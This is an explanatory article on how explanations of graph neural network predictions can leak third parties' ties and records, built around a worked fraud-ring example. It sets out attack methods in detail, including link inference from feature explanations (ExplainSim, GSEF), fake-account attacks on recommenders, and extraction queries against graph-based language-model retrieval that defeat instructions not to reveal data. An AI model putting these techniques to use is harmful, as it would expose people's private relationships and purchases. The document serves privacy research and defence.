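# Privacy and manipulation risks of explaining models that use social ties

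## How models that use social ties work and how they are explained

A relational model is a machine-learning model whose output about one person, account or item depends on the others linked to it. Payment firms use such models to look for fraud, and online platforms use them to recommend products and friends. An explainer is a method that identifies the inputs behind a given output. Explaining a relational model's output about one person creates a privacy risk, because the explanation can disclose facts about a third party, and a security risk, because an adversary can learn from it which links to forge or hide.

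Both risks arise from the model's arithmetic, which is easier to follow in a network small enough to compute by hand. Five accounts at an invented payment firm belong to Ana, Ben, Dev, Elif and Carla. Ana and Ben have logged in from the same tablet, and Ben and Dev from the same phone. Dev has sent money to Elif, Elif to Carla, and Carla to Ana, so the five accounts form a ring. Ben and Dev are fraudsters. The other three are honest, and Ana is just Ben's flatmate. Over the past year, customers disputed 18 payments to Ben, 3 to Dev, 3 to Carla, and none to Ana or Elif. The firm's model still flags Ana for fraud because she and Ben have used the same tablet.

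Each account is usually called a node and each recorded link an edge. An edge between people or accounts is called a tie. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes graphs used in fraud detection that link accounts through shared devices, addresses and payment instruments. It rates a shared device as stronger evidence of collusion than a single transaction.

### How Ben's record enters Ana's score

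The usual relational model is a graph neural network (GNN). It works in layers, and each layer has two steps, which Olatunji and Funke (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, write roughly as follows:

z(i) = AGGREGATE( x(i), { x(j) : j in N(i) } )

new x(i) = TRANSFORM( z(i) )

Here x(i) is the list of numbers that currently describes node i, and N(i) is the set of its direct neighbours. The layer pools the node's numbers with its neighbours' numbers, then passes the result through a function with learned weights. A second layer repeats this on the updated numbers.

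Much of the research on explanations uses one particular GNN, the two-layer graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

X is the table of features, with one row per account and one column per attribute. W₀ and W₁ are tables of weights learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1, so each row of Z gives one account's probability of belonging to each class (here "fraud" and "honest"). Â records which accounts are linked. It starts with a 1 for every pair of linked accounts and for every account paired with itself. The entry for accounts i and j is then divided by √(dᵢ · dⱼ), where d is an account's number of links plus one. This keeps accounts with many links from having too much influence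 on the result.

Suppose the firm records two features, disputed payments and account age. To simplify the arithmetic, we choose weights that leave disputed payments unchanged and ignore age, omit the softmax, and flag any account whose final number is at least 4. Every account in the ring has two links, so d is 3 for each account, every non-zero entry of Â is 1/3, and aggregation averages the values of an account and its two neighbours.

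After the first layer, Ana's value is (0 + 18 + 3)/3 = 7, Ben's is (18 + 0 + 3)/3 = 7 and Carla's is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. The second layer averages these three values, which gives Ana a final value of 5. The model flags Ana, Ben (7) and Dev (5.3). It does not flag Carla or Elif, who each have a final value of 3.3.

None of those 5 points come from Ana's own record. Ben's 18 disputes contribute 4 points. They reach Ana across the shared tablet in either the first layer or the second, and each of these two routes has a weight of 1/9. Carla contributes another 0.67, and the last 0.33 comes from Dev, who has no link to Ana.

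*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a node's computation graph, meaning the surrounding nodes and edges that feed its prediction, fully determines what the model uses. In a two-layer model, that graph reaches two steps out. Its size grows roughly as the average number of links raised to the number of layers, so in a network where people have 20 links each, about 400 third parties can contribute to one person's score.

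### What different explainers output about Ana

The explainers that need the least computation use gradients. Grad takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that input. For Ana's own features, Grad gives 0.33 for disputed payments and 0 for account age. Grad-Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Ana has no disputed payments, so her Grad-Input explanation is zero for every feature. Both are feature explanations, which score attributes and don't identify neighbours. But Grad-Input can also be applied to everyone's rows of the table, where it gives Ben 4, Carla 0.67 and Dev 0.33, their exact contributions to Ana's score.

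GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, learns a mask instead. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every edge in the computation graph and to every feature, runs the model on the masked input, and adjusts the numbers to keep the original prediction probable and the mask small. It then drops the edges with low numbers. The remaining edges form an edge explanation, which shows the neighbours or edges that mattered most. For Ana, this would be the tie to Ben, because with only that edge her score would be 9, well above the threshold. In the paper's example of an imaginary social network, the model predicts that a person will like basketball, and the explanation points to the friends who enjoy ball games.

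Zorro, by Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), either selects or leaves out each node and feature. Starting with nothing selected, it repeatedly adds whichever node or feature best preserves the prediction, until the selection passes a preset threshold. To test a selection, it holds the chosen values fixed, fills in everything else with random values from the dataset, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. For Ana, the selection would be Ben and disputed payments. Ben's record alone adds 4 points and the other counts cannot be negative, so she stays flagged in every random draw.

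Explanations from Zorro and GNNExplainer have one part about features and another about nodes or edges, so whether Ana learns about Ben depends on which part the firm shares.

GraphLIME, by Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), explains predictions only by features, so there is no second part to withhold. It collects the accounts within a few steps of Ana, together with their features and the model's predictions for them, and fits a simpler statistical model to that data. The fitting procedure favours features on which the predictions strongly depend, drops redundant ones, and returns the top K. For Ana, with K set to 1, it should return "disputed payments" (assuming the five account ages have no accidental pattern). The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes ignoring nodes and edges as a shortcoming of GraphLIME. For privacy, the omission looks like an advantage,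 although feature explanations can leak ties too.

All of these are factual explanations, in that they look for what supports the existing prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), searches for the fewest edges whose deletion flips a node's class. It minimises

L = L_pred + β · L_dist

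where L_pred pushes the prediction away from its original class for as long as it has not flipped, L_dist counts the deleted edges, and β sets the balance between them. Over several hundred rounds the method keeps the smallest deletion that works. For Ana the result is "without the tie to Ben, no flag": her score would fall from 5 to about 1. No other single deletion does it. Cutting the tie to Carla would actually raise the score to 6.5, because Carla's modest record was diluting Ben's.

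Factual and counterfactual explanations agree here, but they can differ. If Ana had shared devices with two fraudsters, either tie alone might be enough to keep the flag, but lifting it could require removing both.

Lucic and colleagues tested their method on three synthetic graphs. It deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, and failed to find deletions that changed the prediction for 7%, 21% and 39% of nodes. The published version can only delete edges. Lucic and colleagues note that adversarial attacks also look for small changes that alter a prediction, and that one difference is intent. Explanations can guide forgery because the intent depends on the person reading them.

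### How researchers measure explanations, attacks and protection

Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. In the ring, Ben–Dev, Elif–Carla and Carla–Ana join nodes with the same label, while Ana–Ben and Dev–Elif do not, so homophily is 3/5, or 0.6. A graph with low homophily is heterophilic. Bahi places citation and social networks at the high end and fraud graphs at the low end, since fraudsters connect to honest accounts as camouflage. Much of the evidence comes from citation networks. The most common test set, Cora, has 2,708 research papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. An attack that relies on linked nodes being similar may therefore work well on Cora but badly on a payment network.

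Fidelity is how well the parts picked out by an explanation reproduce the model's output on their own. Funke and colleagues define it as the share of random fill-ins, of the kind Zorro uses, that leave the predicted class unchanged. (Lucic and colleagues use the same word for the share of nodes whose prediction survives the proposed deletions, where a low number is good.) Fidelity alone is too easy to satisfy, since the complete input reproduces the output perfectly. Researchers therefore also measure sparsity, or how little of the input the explanation uses. Funke and colleagues rescale the mask so that its values p(f) add up to 1 and compute the entropy

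H(p) = −Σ p(f) · log p(f)

which is 0 when a single feature carries all the weight and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of features, when the weight is spread evenly. Confusingly, then, a low number means a sparse explanation. The scale is easier to read if one converts the entropy back into a count of equally weighted features. These are the results of Funke and colleagues for a graph convolutional network on Cora, which has 1,433 features:

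| Explainer | Fidelity | Entropy of feature mask | Roughly equivalent number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.15 | 4.08 | 59 |
| Grad-Input | 0.15 | 4.07 | 59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 7.27 | 1,433 |
| Zorro (threshold 0.85) | 0.87 | 1.91 | 7 |
| Zorro (threshold 0.98) | 0.97 | 2.69 | 15 |
| Empty explanation | 0.15 | – | 0 |

The gradient methods do no better than selecting nothing. GNNExplainer's feature mask is spread about as evenly as mathematically possible, marking practically every feature as equally important, so its fidelity is little evidence of which features matter. Zorro has the highest fidelity, but it is also designed to optimise fidelity. A faithful explanation is faithful only to the model, so it would accurately reproduce the mistake about Ana.

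AUC and average precision are the standard measures for attacks that guess hidden links. Suppose five accounts form ten possible pairs, five of them linked, and an attacker ranks the pairs from most to least likely to be linked. The linked pairs rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th and 8th. AUC is the chance that a random linked pair ranks above a random unlinked one. This happens in 20 of the 25 possible comparisons, so AUC is 0.8, while random guessing would average 0.5. Average precision uses the share of pairs that are linked among those ranked at or above each linked pair. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, and their mean, the average precision, is about 0.84.

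Average precision depends heavily on how rare true links are. Olatunji and Funke, following earlier work, test on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, where random guessing scores about 0.5. In the full Cora dataset, only about one pair in 675 is linked. An attacker who has to search every pair would therefore get far more false alarms than in a balanced test.

Protection has its own yardstick. Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e to the power ε. On a graph one has to say what counts as a record. Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, take it to be a single tie: two graphs G and G′ are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one undirected edge, and a release method M must satisfy, for every set of outputs O,

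P( M(G) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(G′) ∈ O ) + δ

The term δ allows for a small probability of failure, and setting it to 0 gives "pure" differential privacy. Let G be the ring and G′ the ring without the Ana–Ben tie. At ε = 1, no explanation the firm might release can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one graph as under the other, so Ana's explanation gives only weak evidence about the tablet. At ε = 8, the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee on its own rules out very little. ε is the privacy budget, and repeated releases use it up. Under the basic accounting rule, k explanations use k times ε. This version of the guarantee covers the tie but not Ben's disputed payments, because Yao and Zhao treat node features as public.

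### Who receives an explanation, and what an attacker holds

How much an explanation discloses depends on who reads it as well as what it contains. Ana, the person judged, knows her own record and presumably knows her flatmate, Ben. If an explanation names him, she learns that the firm connects the two of them and holds something against him. A fraud analyst inside the firm can probably open the whole graph, so the same explanation discloses almost nothing new to that analyst. Yao and Zhao consider a different analyst, to whom the data owner releases explanations while keeping the ties secret. Regulators may also need explanations, because a flag has consequences, such as a frozen account or a declined payment, and Bahi notes that financial controls require decisions that someone can audit. Publication is the extreme case, because the explanation reaches the public and every potential attacker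 at once and the firm cannot take it back.

A business partner is the least obvious recipient of explanations and perhaps the most tempted to misuse them. Olatunji and Funke imagine two departments of one multinational. The product department has data on users' behaviour, the marketing department has records of who interacts with whom, and privacy law forbids sharing the interactions. Marketing trains a GNN on both datasets and lets the product department query it. Each query returns a prediction and a feature explanation. The product department already had the features, but it can use these results to try to work out the interactions.

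That recipient already has a lot of information. Attacks differ mainly in how much they assume the attacker has. The weakest attacker has only explanations, typically for many nodes, whereas Ana has a single explanation about herself. A stronger attacker also has the nodes' features and labels, as the product department might. The strongest has the model itself. GraphMI, an earlier attack that Olatunji and Funke use for comparison, needs no explanations but assumes access to the model's internal parameters as well as the features and labels. Yao and Zhao design for an attacker at this level, treating the trained model as public and only the ties as secret. Such an attacker can rerun the calculation. If he knows the rest of the ring but is unsure about the tie to the tablet, he can compute Ana's score with the tie (5) and without it (about 1). He then needs only her real score to tell whether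 the tie exists.

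## Explanations that name other people

If the firm sends Ana the counterfactual "You would not have been flagged without your tie to Ben", anyone who reads it learns of the tie without rerunning the model.

Direct disclosure happens when an explanation states a fact about a third party. A reader only has to understand and believe the statement to learn the fact. Inference also requires background knowledge, a calculation or another explanation, and the reader may reach a false conclusion.

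Ana's counterfactual reveals that the firm has linked her to Ben, and she will probably conclude that Ben's record is bad, although the explanation does not say so. She could be wrong. If Ben had no disputed payments and Dev had 40, Dev's record would affect Ana's score through Ben. Her score would still be about 5, and cutting her tie to Ben would still clear her. The explanation would be true, but it would make an honest flatmate look like a fraudster.

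A conclusion about Ben leaks his shop record only if it depends on that record. Someone who knows that Ben likes crime novels can guess that he bought the latest bestseller, but this guess doesn't leak his record, because it would be just as good if he had never used the shop.

### Why edge explanations disclose ties by construction

GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer both choose from the edges already in the graph, so every edge they return is a tie that the firm has on record. Even an explanation with low fidelity to the model reveals these ties. Olatunji and Funke restrict their study to feature explanations because, they remark, an adversary can trivially reconstruct large parts of a neighbourhood from node or edge explanations.

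Explanations that each reveal one link can together disclose much of a graph. Suppose a service explains its output for each of the 2,708 papers in Cora by showing one of that paper's links. Each link joins two papers, so it can appear in at most two explanations. The service therefore discloses at least 1,354 different links, about a quarter of the links in the graph.

An edge explanation can include edges that don't involve its recipient. Ana's could include the phone that Ben and Dev share, and she may never have heard of Dev. Counterfactuals that delete edges have the same problem. Yao and Zhao, who propose a private alternative, point out that the explainer must access the sensitive ties to find the deletion, and that releasing the result discloses them. A counterfactual that adds an edge would disclose that the edge is missing.

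### What the recipient knew, and whether the third party had a say

Suppose the firm tells Ana only that it flagged her "because of a shared device". The only device she has shared is a tablet, and only with her flatmate Ben, so the explanation identifies him as surely as his name would. If she had instead used a computer in a public library, it would not point to anyone. Ana already knew that she and Ben shared the tablet, but now she learns that the firm treats her link to him as a reason to flag her. Ben did not agree to this disclosure, and it is hard for him to use whatever legal rights he has over his data when he doesn't know the disclosure happened.

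Airbnb has sent real messages of this kind. Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users* (2023) describes a woman named Amanda whom the company banned for being "closely associated with a person who isn't allowed to use Airbnb". The message contained no name, but she had booked with her boyfriend's credit card, and he had a criminal record. She knew about the record already. The message added that Airbnb had banned him and had connected the two of them. After a reporter asked about the case, Airbnb invited the boyfriend to appeal, and said that Amanda could return if he could. So this third party did get a chance to object, and her access depended on the outcome. (The article does not describe the system that made the connection, which may not be a GNN.)

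"Recommended because a friend liked it" looks milder, since a platform can ask people in advance whether friends may see what they like. Purchases are more sensitive. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) discusses explanations that trace a path through the graph, such as "you received this item because you follow someone who bought another item in the same category." This tells the recipient what someone she follows bought. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma, 2011) gives the extreme case. If you have one friend, and a site recommends only what your friends buy, the recommendations reveal that friend's entire shopping history even without a stated reason.

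A list of mutual friends names only people the viewer already knows, but each name also discloses that person's friendship with the profile's owner. Suppose the ring is a social network and Ben hides his friend list, which is the only way the site lets him object to such disclosures. Elif is Dev's friend but not Ben's. If she opens Ben's profile and the site shows Dev as a mutual friend, it has disclosed a friendship that Ben chose to hide.

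Jin, Joshi and Anwar (2013), in *Mutual-friend based attacks in social network systems*, studied attacks that combine many such queries. In one of their simulations, an attacker with a single account identified more than 60% of a user's friends. The university's own report on the study, Pitt Chronicle's *When Friends Create Enemies*, adds that the data covered 63,731 Facebook users in New Orleans and more than a million friendships. With 100 compromised accounts, an attacker found on average 67% of a target's hidden "distant neighbours", meaning friends of friends or people one step further away. The friendships were real, but the researchers ran the queries offline, so an attacker might learn less from a live site that limits queries.

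Unlike the other cases, the counterfactual that shows Ana which tie to cut gives her a reason to act. She may stop sharing the tablet or the flat. If she stops sharing the flat and Dev's record is the real cause, Ben loses a flatmate because of a calculation he cannot see or correct.

### Inferring purchases from public recommendations

A "Customers who bought this item also bought" list both recommends items and explains why, without naming any customer. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *You Might Also Like* that such lists can still expose individual purchases because they change over time. Suppose an attacker knows from Ben's public reviews that he owns five obscure books. If a sixth title then rises in the related-items lists of all five, Ben has probably just bought it, because hardly anyone else owns all five.

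They tested this idea on several services, using records that people had made public or had agreed to share, so that they could check the results:

| Service | People and what the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch (opinion questions) | 5 volunteers, 15 answers each | A third of the hidden answers inferred without error |
| LibraryThing (books) | 3 very active users, 200 books each | 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90% |
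| Last.fm (music) | 9 users, 500 most-played tracks each | For one user, 557 correct inferences at 21% accuracy, or 7 at 70% |
| Simulated shop using Netflix ratings | Sample of 10,000 users; targets had at least 100 public ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings inferred at 90% accuracy, or 7.5% at 80% |

The researchers had no Amazon purchase records to check their inferences against, so they could confirm one only when the customer later reviewed the item. One of the three cases they describe involved a gay-themed film.

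In a test with simulated Hunch users, the attack got 74% of the hidden answers right, while a standard statistical predictor working from the same published figures got 34%. Unlike the predictor, which guesses from what similar people do, the attack detects the effect of one person's actual answers, and it fails if that person is not in the data.

The samples are tiny, though, and favour the attacker. The LibraryThing users added 30 to 40 books a month for four months, so the six inferences at 90% accuracy recovered only about five of the 120 to 160 books. Calandrino and colleagues also found stronger results on smaller sites, where one purchase changes the lists more. Even when an attacker can infer few purchases, exposing just one can harm someone if it reveals an illness.

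Objecting was also difficult. Amazon let customers exclude a purchase from their own recommendations, but someone worried about privacy would want to stop the purchase from affecting what Amazon recommended to other people.

### What privacy costs a social recommender

Machanavajjhala and colleagues asked how good recommendations based on social ties can be under differential privacy. In their experiments, they protected only the ties that do not involve the recipient, assuming that people know their own connections. For Ana, this would protect the phone shared by Ben and Dev but not the tablet. They defined accuracy as the expected usefulness of a recommendation divided by the usefulness of the best possible one. One measure of usefulness was the number of friends the recipient and the recommended person have in common.

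The argument starts from the least useful candidate in the network. Adding some number of edges, t, would turn that candidate into the most useful one. Under differential privacy, changing one edge can multiply the chance of recommending the candidate by at most e^ε, so t changes can multiply it by at most e^(εt). The system must therefore already give this useless candidate some minimum chance, and must do the same for the millions of others like it. That leaves less for the good candidates:

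accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / ( n − k + (k + 1) · e^(εt) )

Here n is the number of accounts and k is the number of good candidates, those whose usefulness is more than (1 − c) times that of the best candidate. With n = 400 million, k = 100, c = 0.99, t = 150 and ε = 0.1, accuracy cannot exceed about 0.46.

People with few friends fare worst, because a stranger needs fewer new edges to become their best match. If someone's best candidate shares three friends with them, four new edges are usually enough. At ε = 1, the factor e^(εt) is then only about 55, which is tiny compared with the 96,403 accounts in the Twitter sample used in the experiments. In that sample, 95% of accounts would get an accuracy below 0.03 at ε = 1 whatever the algorithm, and 79% would stay below 0.3 even at ε = 3. Results were milder in a smaller, denser network of Wikipedia votes, where at least 30% of accounts would get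 less than 0.4 at ε = 1.

Gilbert, Liu and Yu (2015), in *On Differentially Private Online Collaborative Recommendation Systems*, reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that there is little trade-off between quality and privacy, but for systems that pool users' opinions, where the secret is an opinion rather than a tie. They prove that any non-trivial algorithm has to give up a certain amount of privacy, and claim that a system can make good recommendations while giving up little more.

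A site whose friend-based recommendations are accurate for most people probably already leaks social ties. Adding "because your friend Ben bought it" directly discloses what someone might otherwise only have inferred.

### Newer systems that return people and relationships

Recent explainers for GNN recommenders can identify influential people exactly. Johnson and Cohen (2026), in *xLightGCN*, explain LightGCN, a widely used recommender that omits the ReLU and the learned weights between layers. Without them, a user's final list of numbers is a weighted sum of the starting numbers of all nearby users and items. The contribution of node v to the score of item i for user u is then

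a(v) = c(u,v) · ( e(v) · e(i) )

where c(u,v) is the weight with which v's starting numbers e(v) reach u, and the product in brackets measures how well they match the item's final numbers e(i). The method makes the same calculation from the item's side, keeps the k largest contributors on each side, and draws a path from each one to the user or the item.

In an example from Gowalla, a dataset of places that people visited, k = 15 accounts for 69% of the score. Each edge in the dataset's graph records a visit, so a path that leads to another user also shows somewhere that user has been. Johnson and Cohen intend the method for developers and auditors, who may well have access to the data anyway, and do not consider what the "most influential peers" would lose if the platform showed its users the same picture.

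*MMP-Refer* (2026) retrieves paths from recommendation data and uses their text to help a language model write explanations. If a path ran through another customer, the explanation could paraphrase that customer's review, and deleting their name would not remove the paraphrase.

Other language models answer questions from a graph. Software first extracts entities such as people, firms and phone numbers, and the relationships between them, from a set of documents. For each question, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and passes it to the model. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built such graphs from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 medical dialogues, then sent queries designed to extract their contents. In a targeted attack on the Enron data, the answers exposed 74% of the relationships that the system had retrieved. With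 the same language model and ordinary document retrieval, the figure was 6.3%.

These are shares of what the system retrieved for each query, not of the whole graph. A targeted attack exposed about 5% of the entities in the whole medical graph after 50 queries and over 27% after 250. Exposure depended heavily on how requests were worded. In the targeted Enron test, generic requests exposed less than 1% of the retrieved relationships, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to come across much by accident. Instructing the model not to reveal sensitive data made little difference to the attack.

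### Dropping names, grouping neighbours and giving only the type of link

Leaving out the name does not always hide the person. If m people fit the rest of the explanation, and the recipient has no reason to suspect one more than another, a guess is right with probability 1/m. For Ana and the tablet, m is 1. Ghazimatin and colleagues raise this objection to anonymised paths, because people know whom they follow and can often guess the buyer if they follow only a few. The firm may not know m, because it can depend on facts such as how many people live in Ana's flat.

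Leaving out the name can also harm the recipient. Vice reported in a second article that Airbnb banned a host in Austin in October 2022 over an association that it refused to identify. She had to work out that Airbnb probably meant her mother's partner, for whom she had tried to set up an account. Without a name, she could not properly dispute the connection. After a reporter intervened, Airbnb reviewed the case, decided that the association was "not close enough", and reinstated her without any new information.

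Removing every name from a network still leaves its structure. *Privacy Preserving Social Network Publication Against Mutual Friend Attacks* (2014) considers an adversary who knows only how many friends two people have in common. According to the paper, that number can be enough to find their edge in a published network, along with any email content or payment amounts attached to it.

An explanation that gives only the type of link may still help identify the other person. Ana has two ties, the tablet she shares with Ben and a payment from Carla. "A linked account" could mean either of them, but "a shared device" could only mean Ben.

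Grouping neighbours works better if the group is large and the recipient knows little about its members. Suppose the firm tells Ana that the two accounts linked to hers have an average of 10.5 disputed payments, which makes a total of 21. If Carla mentions that she has had 3, Ana can work out that Ben has had 18. Repeated explanations can also reveal one person's figure. If Ana gains a third contact and the average falls to 9, the total has risen to 27, so the new contact has had 6.

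An attacker can also fill the group of similar users with fake accounts. Calandrino and colleagues describe this attack on recommenders that suggest what the most similar users bought. The fake accounts copy the purchases the attacker already knows the target made, so the target is the only real person in the group. Any new item the system suggests must then come from the target's record. Hidano (2020) also describes an attack that uses fake users against recommenders based on matrix factorisation.

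Limits on what each recipient sees can fail when recipients pool their answers. *Retrieving Hidden Friends* (2019) presents a collusion attack on friend-search engines. The same researchers had earlier worked on protecting these engines against individual requesters. For language-model agents, the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) ranks leaks that build up over a session among the risks that existing work covers least.

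Asking a language model to be vague does not reliably group or anonymise people. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) tested eight models in more than 300 scenarios where agents act for people in social networks, and found that telling the models they could give abstracted answers increased partial disclosure. Liu and colleagues found that summarising the retrieved material reduced leaks from random queries but could increase them when the attacker asked about something specific, because the summary then focused on that subject.

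The firm could leave Ben out of the explanation, but he supplies 4 of Ana's 5 points, so an explanation citing only Carla and Dev would be misleading. Ghazimatin and colleagues try to avoid both problems by citing only the recipient's own actions. Their method, PRINCE, finds the smallest set of those actions whose removal would have changed the top recommendation. In their example, a customer sees a backpack because she bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank; without those actions, the site would have recommended an iPad. The calculation still uses the whole graph, so the explanation accurately reflects the model. It also protects third parties well when the cited actions are common, as buying hiking shoes is, but Ana's relevant action was logging in on the tablet, and citing that would identify Ben.

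## Inferring hidden ties from explanations that list only features

If the firm releases only feature explanations, Ana's reveals little by itself because it mentions no other account. But linked accounts tend to get similar explanations, so someone with explanations for many accounts can compare them and guess which accounts are linked. This is called link inference, or graph reconstruction when it is done for a whole graph.

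The most likely attacker is an organisation with access to many accounts, such as a product department that is allowed to see users' behaviour but not their interactions. In *LinkTeller*, Wu, Long and colleagues (2021) describe the same arrangement between two divisions of an international internet company, and say it comes from a real case.

### Why linked accounts get similar explanations

The similarity follows from the formula for the two-layer graph convolutional network. Before the softmax, the score of account v for one class is

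s(v) = Σᵤ Â(v,u) · Σₕ W₁(h) · ReLU( p(u,h) )

p(u,h) = Σ_w Â(u,w) · Σ_f x(w,f) · W₀(f,h)

Here h runs over the hidden units, which are the numbers the first layer computes for each account, and f runs over the features. p(u,h) is the input to unit h at account u, and W₁(h) is that unit's weight for the class in question. The sums over u and w cover all accounts, but Â is zero unless two accounts are linked or identical.

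Grad asks what happens to s(v) if one of v's own features, x(v,f), rises slightly. In the first layer the change spreads to v and each of its neighbours, and p(u,h) changes by Â(u,v) · W₀(f,h). ReLU passes this on if the unit is active, meaning that its input is above zero, and blocks it otherwise. In the second layer the change returns from u to v, which multiplies it by Â(v,u). The two edge weights are equal, so the result contains their square:

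∂s(v)/∂x(v,f) = Σᵤ Â(v,u)² · t(u,f)

t(u,f) = Σₕ a(u,h) · W₀(f,h) · W₁(h)

where a(u,h) is 1 if unit h is active at account u and 0 if not. W₀ and W₁ are the same for every account, so the terms t(u,f) differ between accounts only because different units are active. An explanation of Ana's score is therefore a weighted sum of three lists of numbers, one each for Ana, Ben and Carla, although it appears to be about Ana alone.

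In the invented firm's model, each squared weight is 1/9 and every term for disputed payments is 1, which gives Ana's Grad score of 0.33. All five accounts get the same explanation, 0.33 for disputed payments and 0 for account age, so comparing them reveals nothing. That model is unusually simple, with one hidden unit that is active at every node. Olatunji and Funke attacked a model with 32 hidden units, where the pattern of active units can vary from node to node.

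At the opposite extreme is a model with more features, in which the five accounts' lists t(u) are equally long and at right angles to each other. Ana's explanation adds up the lists of Ana, Ben and Carla, and Ben's adds up those of Ana, Ben and Dev, so they have two of three lists in common. Ana and Dev are not linked, and their explanations have only Ben's list in common. The same pattern holds around the whole ring. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, would therefore be 2/3 for linked pairs and 1/3 for unlinked ones, and an attacker could use this difference to reconstruct the ring perfectly without seeing any edges.

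Real models fall between these extremes. A tie always puts both people's lists into both explanations, and mutual friends add more overlap. Two people more than two steps apart have no lists in common, but their explanations can still be similar if the same units are active around them. This is likely if the model assigns them to the same class, especially since the explanations then also use the same weights W₁. Similar explanations can therefore indicate a tie, a mutual friend or only a shared class.

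### From comparing explanations to learning a graph

ExplainSim, the simplest of the attacks that Olatunji and Funke propose, needs nothing but the explanations. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair,

cos(a,b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

and guesses that the most similar pairs are linked. Suppose three accounts have the explanations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The similarity of the first two is 0.94/(0.990 × 0.964), or 0.98. For the first and third it is 0.28. With a cut-off of 0.9, the attacker would guess a tie in the first case and none in the second.

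GSEF (short for Graph Stealing with Explanations and Features) is for an attacker who also has the nodes' features and labels. Instead of judging each pair separately, it searches for a graph that would make all this information fit together:

1. Two "edge generators" each hold a table with one adjustable number for every pair of nodes. One table starts with the cosine similarities of the features and the other with those of the explanations.
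2. GSEF limits the numbers to between 0 and 1, makes each table symmetric and rescales it, then adds the two tables and caps the sums at 1. Each entry is now the probability of an edge, and GSEF draws a graph from these probabilities.
3. It damages a copy of the features and a copy of the explanations. If the values are only 0 or 1, it changes 20% of the ones to zeros, and otherwise it adds random noise to 20% of the values.
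4. Two small GNNs, called denoising autoencoders, try to restore the damaged copies with the help of the drawn graph. A third GNN uses the graph and the features to predict the labels.
5. GSEF adds up the errors and adjusts the tables and the three networks to reduce the total.

The total error is

L = L_features + L_explanations + L_labels

A guessed edge lowers the error if the two nodes help to restore each other's missing values or predict each other's labels. This works well where linked nodes are alike, but the graph that works best for these tasks may not be the real one. Size is also a problem because each table has a row and a column for every node. That makes about 7.3 million entries for Cora's 2,708 papers, and it would make a trillion for a million customers.

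Olatunji and Funke also tried three variants. GSEF-concat joins features and explanations end to end, GSEF-mult multiplies them, and GSE uses only the explanations.

### Results on citation, trust and credit networks

They compared their attacks with four that use no explanations. FeatureSim applies cosine similarity to the features themselves. Link stealing compares the model's predictions for two nodes, GraphMI uses the model's internal parameters, and SLAPS is the graph-learning method that GSEF is based on. For each test, they picked 10% of the nodes at random, took all edges touching them, and added an equal number of unlinked pairs.

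The six datasets differ greatly in what an edge means. These are the AUC scores for Grad explanations:

| Dataset | An edge records | Features per node | Best attack without explanations | ExplainSim | GSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a citation | 1,433 | 0.856 (GraphMI) | 0.984 | 0.948 |
| CoraML | a citation | 300 | 0.808 (GraphMI) | 0.890 | 0.902 |
| CiteSeer | a citation | 3,703 | 0.890 (FeatureSim) | 0.991 | 0.969 |
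| PubMed | a citation | 500 | 0.888 (FeatureSim) | 0.987 | 0.788 |
| Bitcoin | one trader's trust rating of another | 8 | 0.597 (SLAPS) | 0.681 | 0.700 |
| Credit | similar spending and payment patterns | 13 | 0.723 (SLAPS) | 0.861 | 0.881 |

On the citation networks, comparing gradients usually beats every other attack, including GraphMI, which has far more access. It often beats GSEF too, even though GSEF uses the same explanations plus other information, so extra information can dilute a strong signal.

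Bitcoin is the only one of the six datasets whose edges record dealings between people, and the attacks do much worse on it. The best result, 0.709 for GSEF with Grad-Input explanations, fell to 0.557 when Olatunji and Funke repeated the evaluation with 100 combinations of trained attack and test set instead of ten. GSEF's result for CoraML also fell, from 0.902 to 0.801. The two researchers call the variations relatively small, which is true for most of the results but not for these. ExplainSim involves no random training, so its 0.681 is the more dependable figure for Bitcoin.

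Some of the Bitcoin results are far below 0.5. GSE scores 0.229 with Grad explanations, so it usually ranks unlinked pairs above linked ones. An attacker who knew this could reverse the ranking and get 0.771, better than any result that Olatunji and Funke report for that dataset. The information more likely comes from the labels than from the explanations, because GSE scores almost the same (0.236) with GraphLIME, whose explanations are useless to ExplainSim on this network.

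The Credit results are less worrying than they look. Edges in that dataset join people with similar spending and payment patterns, so they aren't relationships that anyone formed or might want to hide, and the features should reveal many of them. GSEF-concat also scores 0.825 or 0.826 with every explainer tested on Credit, however little the explanations contain. Much of its improvement over SLAPS therefore probably doesn't come from the content of the explanations.

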